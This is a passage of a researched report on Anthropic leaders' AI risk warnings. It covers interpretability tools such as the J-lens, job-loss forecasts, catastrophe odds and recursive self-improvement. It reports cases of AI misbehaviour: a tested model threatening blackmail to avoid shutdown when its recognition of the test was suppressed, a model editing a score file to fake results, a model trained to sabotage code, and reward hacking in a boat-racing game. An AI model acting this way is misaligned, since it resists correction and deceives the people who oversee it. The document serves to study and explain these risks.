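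Others doubted his preferred alternative because future models might reason in internal codes that people can't read, which would make the chain of thought useless as a check. Companies also train a model's outputs heavily to sound friendly, so its internal activity might be more reliable evidence. But one commenter who favoured other safeguards was sceptical that evidence from inside a model would convince anybody else that the model was deceptive. If that commenter is right, interpretability is unlikely to supply the compelling proof Amodei hoped for.

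Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the title of Nanda's post implies. Amodei had written that interpretability was one tool among several, and Nanda corrected his post after noticing that Amodei had not called it the only reliable path. They still disagree about how much to expect of it. Nanda's doubts concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he admitted that he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover before it arrives.

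Nanda's team later changed course. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a December 2025 talk, he described giving up on fully reverse-engineering models in favour of methods shown to work on practical tasks. He drew on Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet could tell it was being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he also praised probes, simple detectors that researchers train to spot one thing inside a model. Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, summarised Nanda's view: the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

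### Where the goal stands in late 2026

Anthropic's most important result since the essay also came from a fairly simple tool. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a model's internal state into a list of words. A language model processes text in stages called layers. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to the state at one layer would alter the state at the last layer, then averaged the results over positions in 1,000 passages of text. This average is J = E[∂h′/∂h], where h is the state at the earlier layer, h′ is the state at the last layer, and E denotes the average. Multiplying a state by J and applying the model's usual final step gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those the state generally makes the model more likely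 to say, immediately or later.

Some of these words never appear in the output. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, gives the example of asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens partway through, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The researchers call the patterns a "global workspace" after a theory that the brain has a small shared store of information that all its specialised parts can use. The store they found in Claude accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but without it, multi-step reasoning almost disappears.

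Anthropic had already used interpretability to study how models behave in safety tests, and the lens gave it another way to do so. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it wrote anything, and when researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test, which ordinary testing would not have revealed.

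The lens also helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The edit was visible without the lens, which mainly added evidence about intent. The behavior was closer to the "cheating on the test" that Amodei had acknowledged in 2025 than to the pursuit of power he wanted to be able to detect. In a separate trial on a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model's answers looked unremarkable.

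Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including Nanda, whose comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose parameters are public, and planned to try the lens on Google's Gemini. He expected it to be good at suggesting what might be wrong with a model and less good at confirming it. He thought it would miss important things and raise many false alarms, but that almost no existing interpretability technique would do better. He expected some of the effect in the blackmail result to be real, but he had reservations because suppressing a pattern may just stop the model from writing certain words, which then changes what it writes next.

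Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that the lens can identify only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and that its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Another of their experiments is in tension with Amodei's rule about keeping the scan separate from training. They trained a model on the ethical reflections it would give if somebody interrupted a task, but not on its behaviour in the task itself. It then behaved dishonestly less often, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. The researchers didn't train on the lens readings, so they followed the rule as worded. But they used what they had learned from the lens to change what it would show, and a reassuring reading from such a model is weaker evidence than it would have been before. As a further check, they removed the new patterns. This largely undid the improvement,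 which suggests that the patterns were affecting behaviour.

By October 2026, Anthropic was routinely using these methods. In an update to its safety roadmap on the 19th, it wrote that interpretability had become "an important part" of how it assesses a model's alignment. That is progress since April 2025, when Amodei could cite little more than an exercise with a planted fault, but it is still well short of the goal of reliably detecting most problems. To judge whether Anthropic has met that goal, outsiders would need to know how many hidden faults its auditors find with these tools, how many they miss, and how often the tools raise false alarms. In his commentary, Nanda asked for more data of this kind on the J-lens.

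## Interviews: job losses and the odds of catastrophe

On 28 May 2025, about five weeks after Amodei published his essay on interpretability, the news site Axios published his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. His October 2024 essay had discussed job losses without giving a date or a figure. Interviewers were still asking him about the forecast a year later. They also asked how likely AI was to end in disaster, and he gave his odds mostly in interviews rather than in his essays.

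### The warning to Axios

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases Amodei as saying that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The only unemployment figure it quotes directly from him comes from a scenario in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". But he didn't dispute the paraphrase when Bloomberg put it to him a year later, so it is fair to treat the forecast as his.

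Businesses were then using AI mainly to help people do their jobs. Amodei expected them to shift towards having it do the whole job, perhaps within "a couple of years or less". Axios suggested that employers might first stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their remaining workers with AI. If so, the first sign would be weak hiring of young people, and unemployment might not rise much until later.

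Amodei said he was speaking out because AI companies have a duty to be honest about what is coming and because most of the workers at risk did not know it. He had spent the same day on stage promoting Claude 4, and he said critics told him he was just hyping his product. He replied that they should consider what would follow if the warnings were right.

He also had a political reason. He argued that democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have because the economy needs their work, and that if many of them could no longer contribute, "things become kind of scary". This argument connects economic disruption to the seizure of power, two categories that his later essay treats separately.

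The remedies he discussed were mostly mild, such as public warnings and better data on how people use AI at work. The exception was a "token tax", which would send perhaps 3% of an AI company's revenue from its models to the government for redistribution. He pointed out that this was against his own financial interest. At 3%, the tax would have cost Anthropic about $490 million on its revenue for the first half of 2026. But a tax on every AI company wouldn't put Anthropic at a disadvantage against its rivals, and he raised the idea only as a possibility. Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars. At 3%, raising even $1 trillion in a year would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, roughly the annual output of the US economy.

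He did not suggest slowing down. He compared AI progress to a train that people could not stop but could still steer "10 degrees in a different direction".

### How the forecast changed

Amodei returned to the forecast at an Axios event in Washington that September. He said mass job loss wasn't certain, because nobody can be sure of anything when an exponential is moving so quickly (Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025)). According to an Axios newsletter from the event, he also said the government might need to support displaced office workers "in the next one to five years". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* reports that he gave the same range in a television interview with Anderson Cooper on 16 November, while admitting that the scale and timing were hard to predict.

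The fairest date to hold him to is May 2030, the end of the range he first gave, because a range that restarts with each interview would never end.

His January 2026 essay repeated the warning and called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, an interview with Ross Douthat for The New York Times, he spoke of disruption within "low single digit numbers of years" and said his concern was whether people could adapt fast enough.

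Amodei sounded more hopeful on 5 May 2026, when he brought up the Jevons paradox on stage in New York beside Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. By the same logic, if AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal work becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and the number of lawyers may grow. Amodei repeated his 2024 argument that workers become more productive as long as AI can do only 90% of their job.

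In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) interpreted this as a change of story. He suggested that either Amodei had learned something new or the old warning had become too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Lichtenberg also noted that Amodei undercut the theory almost immediately by adding that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways. If new demand for lawyers appears years after someone loses a job, it does little to help that person.

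A simpler explanation, and probably the right one, is that his opinion didn't change that spring and he just emphasized the optimistic half of his 2024 argument to an audience from finance. The other half was that AI would eventually do the remaining 10% as well. He made both halves of the argument again in *Inside Anthropic* (2026), an interview that Bloomberg filmed on 30 April, five days before the event with Dimon, and released in June. Asked whether the figure was still 50%, he said he didn't know exactly but was "still the same order of concern". AI was making people more productive for now, he said, but "eventually it gets close to 100%". He said he had already seen the beginnings of this at Anthropic, where for some engineers it might be better to let the AI do the work alone.

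In a June essay, Amodei wrote that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪* (2026), a report on the essay by the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites Business Insider's explanation that AI executives sounded more optimistic because their companies were preparing to sell shares. This explanation fits Amodei's appearance in May but not his June essay, when the listing was closer.

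Amodei says people misremember the original forecast. In the extended version of the Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he complained that people cut his remarks down to three seconds of doom. By his account, he had said that he didn't know what would happen but that this was "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be", and he had talked about solutions from the beginning. He is right about the solutions, which take up a good part of the 2025 Axios article. The article also used the word "could" and called the 20% scenario "very possible", but it didn't report him saying that he didn't know. He may have said so and Axios may have cut it, but by September he was saying something similar.

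### Jensen Huang's objections

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been the most prominent critic of these warnings. In a 2026 interview with Axios, he said anyone who wanted to alert the world to AI's power had succeeded and that the industry should now be more careful, because "we're scaring people" (Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*). He thought AI leaders should start by acknowledging that large job losses had not happened. He did not name anyone, but Entrepreneur and The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* both connected his remarks with Amodei.

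Huang's more interesting objection is that Amodei confuses tasks with jobs. AI may take over much of what a worker does without removing the need for the worker. When Bloomberg's Emily Chang raised this, Amodei replied that he had spent about five pages of his January essay on that distinction, and he called the accusation of cheap marketing "itself cheap marketing". His sister Daniela is closer to Huang on this point. In the same programme, she predicted that AI would soon do most of the diagnosing in medicine, while doctors would still examine patients and help them cope. She felt "a little bit more hopeful" than her brother that people would keep finding useful work.

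Huang has sometimes attacked a stronger claim than the one Amodei made. In June 2026 he called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Amodei's forecast covered only half of entry-level office jobs.

The quarrel is also about Amodei's motives. According to an August 2025 Fortune article, critics such as Huang accused Amodei of thinking only he could build AI safely and of wanting to control the industry. In an interview the article covered, Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and said he got very angry when people called him a doomer. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang pressed Amodei about his warnings in person.

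Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use and wants to sell more of them to China, which Amodei has long asked Washington to prevent. Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic. These interests don't make Huang wrong that the predicted job losses haven't appeared, and official data are a better test of that claim than either man's motives.

### The labour market so far

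The evidence most awkward for Amodei came from inside Anthropic. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, published a long essay in July 2026 on 18 months of its research and wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". His main findings, as reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar "bloodbath"* (Lichtenberg, 2026), were that US unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed workers, and the share of people in their prime working years with jobs was near its highest in decades.

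Those are national totals, which could hide trouble in a few occupations, so McCrory also compared workers by their exposure to AI. Unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers automate with Claude than among people in less exposed jobs. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude cannot do every task in any occupation the US Labor Department lists, and complex work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its mistakes. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year.

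The findings for young workers are worse. McCrory acknowledged that employers had been hiring fewer of them in highly exposed jobs over the past year. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their "canaries in the coal mine" research at Stanford, so called because young workers may show the damage first. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and McCrory also found none. In September, Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment.

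These findings are compatible. A graduate who can't get a first job in software may take one in a shop or stay at university, and unemployment doesn't rise in either case. The 19% is also a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean employers cut 19% of the exposed jobs. If employment grew quickly among the peers, the exposed group could have lost very little. Something other than AI may also have caused part of the gap. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls the evidence linking AI to young people's difficulties mixed in its 2026 employment outlook. The same article mentions more than 200,000 job cuts at technology companies in 2026 but warns that AI didn't cause all of them.

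Amodei's forecast therefore looks poor on the size of the job losses and better on where they would begin. In May 2026, the earliest date in his range, unemployment was less than half the bottom of his 10–20% forecast. The rate would have to more than double in under four years to reach even 10% by May 2030. In the process Axios described, employers first quietly stop hiring juniors. The data from 2026 look somewhat like that, but they would look much the same if the process went no further.

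McCrory conceded that if AI begins to automate innovation itself through recursive self-improvement, standard economic models allow for something like the upheaval Amodei fears, but he didn't expect this soon. Anthropic let its own economist publicly contradict its best-known warning, which counts against the suspicion that the company arranges its evidence to frighten people. But a calm report on jobs was also welcome to the company four months before a stock market listing.

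### The odds of disaster

Amodei's stated odds are hard to compare. When a Fortune journalist asked in July 2023 whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune (2023)). On the Logan Bartlett Show that October, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) and Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) both quote these words.

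At the Axios event in September 2025, Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well" (Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025)).

| Date | Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei | 10% or 20% | "This will go wrong" | None given |
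| October 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |

Amodei's numbers don't establish that he grew more worried, because he described a different outcome each time. The middle of his range was 15% in July 2023, and his figure was 25% two years later. But "go wrong" could include many outcomes short of a catastrophe for civilisation, and "really, really badly" could mean such a catastrophe or something less severe. The 25% is also the top of the range he gave in October 2023, so his view may not have changed at all.

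The 2025 answer wasn't a careful estimate. It leaves no room for a future that is partly good and partly bad, such as the scenario he had given Axios four months earlier, in which cancer is cured and a fifth of people are out of work. None of the figures separate loss of control from biological attacks or dictatorship, so readers can't tell from them which of these dangers he thought was growing.

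Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% (Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). He added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about the superintelligence that might follow. His estimate is lower than Amodei's 25%, but it may well be more alarming because it covers only the worst outcome and only the next ten years. Ranking such numbers by size can therefore be misleading. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Amodei's 25% alongside the 10–20% that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives for extinction, but noted that "doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe.

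That month, Huang told CBS News that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0% (Mediafax's *Șeful Nvidia spune că sunt „0% șanse” ca Inteligența Artificială să cucerească*). He called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). His figure doesn't contradict Amodei's odds, because Amodei had attached no date to any of them.

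### Questions and headlines

The odds also changed as other people repeated them. NewsBusters turned "10 to 25 percent" into a headline about a one-in-four chance of destroying humans, which drops the lower part of the range and makes the outcome sound worse. Axios later wrote that Amodei had previously given 25%. A Windows Central headline applied the 2025 figure to job losses and security risks. In the Bloomberg interview, Chang said Amodei had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10 to 25%, and he didn't correct her. He said the danger came from many countries and companies having the technology, and when she compared the risk to boarding an aeroplane, he agreed that "25% is too high". The website that published the transcript wrote that Amodei had "reaffirmed" the range. By November 2026, he was rejecting fixed odds altogether.

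IBTimes UK's headline about video games that November was based on an internal message Amodei had written years earlier at OpenAI. In it, he reportedly suggested that immersive games might keep the unemployed from revolting. The idea was part of a staff discussion, but a reader could easily mistake it for a policy.

Journalists asked Amodei for the odds, and kept asking about jobs once the 2025 forecast was famous, so how often he mentioned either is a poor measure of how much they were on his mind. The points he raised unprompted are better evidence. Chang asked him why the government wouldn't simply take over a company with such powerful technology. He said he was scared of both companies and governments having it, then called for compulsory testing of models before release. When she asked whether he saw himself in Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, he called Oppenheimer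 "a failure case" and said things would end well only with "checks and balances everywhere".

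## The cofounders' newsletter, speeches and interviews

Amodei wrote most of Anthropic's long texts, but two other founders have also warned about catastrophe under their own names. Jack Clark has published a newsletter on AI research since before the company existed, and Jared Kaplan has spoken to senators and newspapers. From October 2025 both men increasingly discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They made it prominent in their public warnings slightly before Amodei did in his essays, though he had raised the possibility years earlier.

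### Import AI

Clark was a journalist when he published the first issue of his newsletter, *Import AI*, on 1 August 2016. It included an item on bias in machine learning. When he joined OpenAI soon afterwards, he told readers he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time, and he continued after helping to found Anthropic. Clark says 70,000 people read it each week.

In a typical issue of *Import AI*, Clark summarises a handful of papers and company announcements, explains under the heading "Why this matters" where each might lead, and finishes with his own short science-fiction story. In *Import AI 480*, he described a glove from Meta that records how people handle objects, and added that a rogue AI might pay people to wear one. He wrote that he had begun reading papers with the question "how would an AI use this" in mind. He often raises dangers when commenting on other people's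 research, so how frequently he mentions a risk depends partly on what researchers have just published.

On the newsletter's description page, Clark identifies himself as a co-founder of Anthropic but doesn't say whether the opinions are his own or the company's. He writes in the first person and chooses the subjects, so the newsletter is best treated as evidence of his own views, just as the essays on Amodei's site are evidence of Amodei's.

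### The UN Security Council, July 2023

On 18 July 2023, a week before Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons, Clark spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and published his text the same day in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023). He said AI threatened peace and security because people could misuse it and because nobody could fully predict it. His example of misuse was a system that helps scientists understand biology and could also help someone build a biological weapon. To explain the unpredictability, he compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. He said a system might behave chaotically after release in ways no laboratory test had revealed, but he did not describe a system that people could no longer stop.

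He was much more direct about corporate power. He asked the diplomats to think of AI as a kind of human labour that kept getting cheaper and that companies could sell at the speed of a computer. Whoever sold it, he said, would gain "immense political leverage". In his introduction to the published text, he added that even a complete solution to safety "may not mean much", because concentrated power could make society so unstable. He knew that many people in AI safety disagreed. His comparison with labour partly explained how a company might gain power from AI, which *Core Views* had not done. He also named his own company's model among those that corporate interests had produced.

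His remedy was mild by comparison. He wanted governments to invest in ways of testing AI systems, because otherwise companies would always know more than the officials regulating them. Without tests, he warned, the world risked regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Testing could make companies more accountable, but it would not spread the computers and money that gave them their power. The following week, Amodei proposed keeping models off the market until they passed safety tests, which would have constrained companies more.

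The press made the speech sound harsher. ClickOrlando's headline (2023) had him telling the council that big tech "can't be trusted to guarantee AI safety". Clark had said that governments could not leave development "solely" to private companies, and the United Nations' official summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, kept the word "solely".

### A decision to be more forthright

In March 2025 Clark announced that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI" that year, especially on how quickly powerful systems were arriving. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the announcement on his blog and said he usually ignored such claims from companies that were raising money and trying to influence policy, but took Clark more seriously because of Clark's newsletter.

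Amodei's essay on interpretability came out the month after the announcement, and his warning about office jobs came a month later. If the company had already decided to speak more openly, louder warnings in 2025 don't by themselves show that its leaders had become more worried.

Clark's own tone did become sharper. That April, commenting on Google DeepMind's view of the safety of very advanced AI, he imagined Ford admitting that its cars might start running over crowds of people and calling this "a long-term research challenge". The comparison, which Willison also quoted, makes AI companies' situation look absurd, and it applies to Anthropic as much as to DeepMind.

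### The creature in the dark

Clark gave the speech "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published it in *Import AI 431* on 13 October (Clark, 2025). He recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be a pile of clothes or a lampshade when he turned on the light. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "true creatures", while others spend a great deal of money to persuade them that they are looking at clothes on a chair.

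Clark's reasons were more ordinary than the image. Over a decade, he had watched more computing power produce one unexpected ability after another, and he saw no technical obstacle to further progress. Developers grow these systems without fully understanding them. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, had found more signs of situational awareness, meaning the model sometimes behaved as though it recognised what it was and what was happening to it.

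He then gave two reasons for being "deeply afraid". The first was misalignment. In 2016 he and Amodei had written about an AI system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The boat circled endlessly through the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. Clark said a language model trained to be helpful was no different, since its developers also reward something that only roughly matches what they want. The second reason was that AI had begun to help build AI. He said self-improving AI did not exist yet, but "AI that improves bits of the next AI" did, and a few years earlier AI had been useless for this purpose.

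The creature is the weakest part of the speech. Clark wrote in a preamble that his argument didn't depend on whether AI systems are truly conscious, but he then said that an "increasingly self-aware" system would surely one day think about how it wanted to be designed. He didn't need that step, because a system that pursues the wrong goal could pass it on to a successor without any inner life, much as the boat went in circles without wanting anything in the human sense.

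His proposals were modest and did not include asking anyone to slow down. He thought AI researchers should spend less time persuading the public of particular dangers and more time listening to trade unions, social groups and religious leaders. In his view, the public should then force companies to release information about whatever worried it, whether that was jobs, children's mental health or misaligned systems. He expected some kind of crisis and wanted disclosure rules in place before it happened.

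### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to Clark on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups. Clark had warned the Security Council about regulatory capture two years earlier.

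Amodei answered a week later in his statement on American AI leadership, where he also agreed with Vice President Vance. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. California's new transparency law, SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

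This answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the subtler charge that a disclosure law burdens least a company that already discloses a lot. Such a law could give Anthropic an advantage over large rivals without harming small ones. Still, if Anthropic was using fear to get favourable rules, it did so clumsily, because it antagonised the administration that would have to approve any federal standard.

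### Kaplan's "biggest decision"

Seven weeks after the dispute, Kaplan told the Guardian that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. *Ultimate risk: AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control*, printed on 2 December 2025, reports that he thought doing so could start a beneficial "intelligence explosion" or be the moment when people lost control. He called it "the biggest decision" and urged governments and society to take part in it.

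Kaplan's emphasis had changed considerably since his calm statement to the Senate forum two years earlier. He was still talking about a future choice rather than existing systems, but he now gave that choice a deadline and tied loss of control to a particular step that a company could take or refuse.

### Clark's odds

In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, Clark (2026) estimated a chance of about 60% that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning that a frontier model could train its own successor without help. If asked for a figure for 2027, he would say 30%. He called this a reluctant view, based mainly on public information.

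Most of his evidence came from tests of the separate skills that AI research requires:

- In the hardest tasks of one test, a model must rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Clark gave these as about 30 seconds in 2022 and 12 hours in 2026.
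- In another test, AI systems gave small language models further training to improve their scores. The best systems reached 25–28%, against 51% for versions that human experts had trained.

Clark argued that these skills might be enough, because ideas that transform the field come along every few years, and in between researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. An AI system could do that work without being very original. He put the odds for 2027 much lower because he thought some originality was still necessary and had seen little of it. As weak evidence against his case, he noted that no AI system had shown a more impressive insight in the ten years since "Move 37", a famous and unexpected move by DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo.

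The tests can't show how much originality is necessary, because in each of them a person chose the goal and decided how to score it. Clark's 60% is more a judgement about the nature of AI research than an extrapolation from data. But it has a deadline, unlike Amodei's odds of disaster. Clark wrote that if nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency.

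He also gave a calculation of how self-improvement might lead to loss of control. Suppose a method of aligning AI is 99.9% accurate, and each generation of AI uses it to build the next. After *n* generations the accuracy is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Clark didn't define "accurate", so the percentages are only illustrative. But the worry is reasonable, since a system that inherited a fault might fail to recognize it in its successor.

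Three days later some of this appeared in the research agenda of the Anthropic Institute, a new body headed by Clark. Axios reported that the agenda used the phrase "intelligence explosion" and included the question of how laboratory leaders, company boards and governments might rehearse for one with a "fire drill". Clark suggested that rival nations might also need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Axios noted that this also helped Anthropic present itself as the responsible AI company.

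### "When AI builds itself"

*When AI builds itself*, the Institute's main publication on the subject, followed on 4 June. In it, Marina Favaro and Clark published internal Anthropic figures to show that AI was already speeding up AI development.

| Measure | Result | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026; low single digits before February 2025 | Doesn't show who decided what to build |
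| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output with AI | About 4 times as much (median of 130 staff, March 2026) | Staff probably overestimated |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Claude also judged the results |
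| Speedup of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025; about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original code was |

All of these figures are self-reported, and people outside Anthropic have no access to the code, staff or work sessions behind them. To their credit, Favaro and Clark stated most of the reservations themselves. But Anthropic sells Claude as a tool for programmers, so the figures that support a warning are also good advertising for the product.

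Whether Claude can choose what to work on matters more than the figures. Favaro and Clark described an experiment in which Claude-powered agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in a week of work. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

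In a second study, the company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the newest model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models were becoming useful for catching mistakes, but they were still much worse than a researcher on the right track.

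Favaro and Clark set out three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they thought unlikely. AI might automate most of the work while people kept setting its direction, which they thought the evidence pointed to. Or AI systems might begin to build their successors on their own, in which case today's rare faults could compound from one generation to the next "until we lose control of them". The company report gave no odds for any of the three, so on this point it was less blunt than Clark's newsletter from a month earlier. The two are otherwise closely related. Both quote Thomas Edison on inspiration and perspiration, and six of the eight people Clark thanked in the newsletter also worked or commented on the report.

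The report went further than either founder had in late 2025 because it discussed stopping AI development. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and Anthropic expected to do so itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that verification would be very difficult, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and thought a pause by one company alone would achieve much less.

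Scientific American described Favaro and Clark as saying that companies should be ready to slow down, which is closer to what they wrote than Fortune's account. Fortune (2026) overstated their position by reporting that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called their report arguably the most important development in a month when the US Commerce Department had also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models.

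### Who said it first, and who said it more bluntly

Anthropic had publicly discussed AI that improves itself before Clark and Kaplan emphasized it in late 2025. Amodei told an interviewer in March 2022 that AI might one day build better versions of itself, and the company discussed AI's role in AI research in *Core Views* a year later. But Amodei mentioned the subject only in a footnote to his October 2024 essay. Clark gave it as one of his two reasons for fear in October 2025, and Kaplan presented it as an urgent public choice that December. Amodei's next long essay on risk appeared in January 2026.

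The cofounders therefore came first by about two or three months, too short a gap to show that they had persuaded Amodei. The order may only reflect who was scheduled to speak that autumn. He wrote in the January essay that one generation of AI might be building the next in only one or two years, sooner than Clark's odds implied four months later. The June report discussed slowing down before Amodei's September essay did, though he had told the Senate in 2023 that safety might require it.

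Clark uses more dramatic language. On 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, he told economists and bankers that the singularity had begun, meaning a period when science and technology advance too fast for people to keep up. Amodei had tried to avoid such science-fiction language. As evidence, Clark cited impressive results in mathematics and a physics test on which an AI model scored 98% after the experts who wrote it found errors in their own answers. These results show that AI can solve very hard problems, but not that science as a whole is advancing that fast. He spent most of the lecture on the benefits, then warned that laboratories could lose control of the technology if they supervised AI-driven research too loosely, and called for restraint in developing it.

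Clark has credited Amodei with foreseeing much of this. In the Berkeley speech, he recalled calling Amodei early in the morning or late at night over the years to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right". Amodei would agree and say there was very little time.

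## The January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, about three months after Clark's speech in Berkeley. It was his fullest account so far of how AI could go wrong, at roughly 20,000 words by Kahn's count. He devotes more of the essay to loss of control than to any other danger, though he sounds more certain about job losses. He also dismisses the idea of slowing AI down, which he asked the whole industry to do less than eight months later.

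### Three rules for discussing risk

The essay's title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Before describing any danger, Amodei sets three rules: avoid doomerism, acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible.

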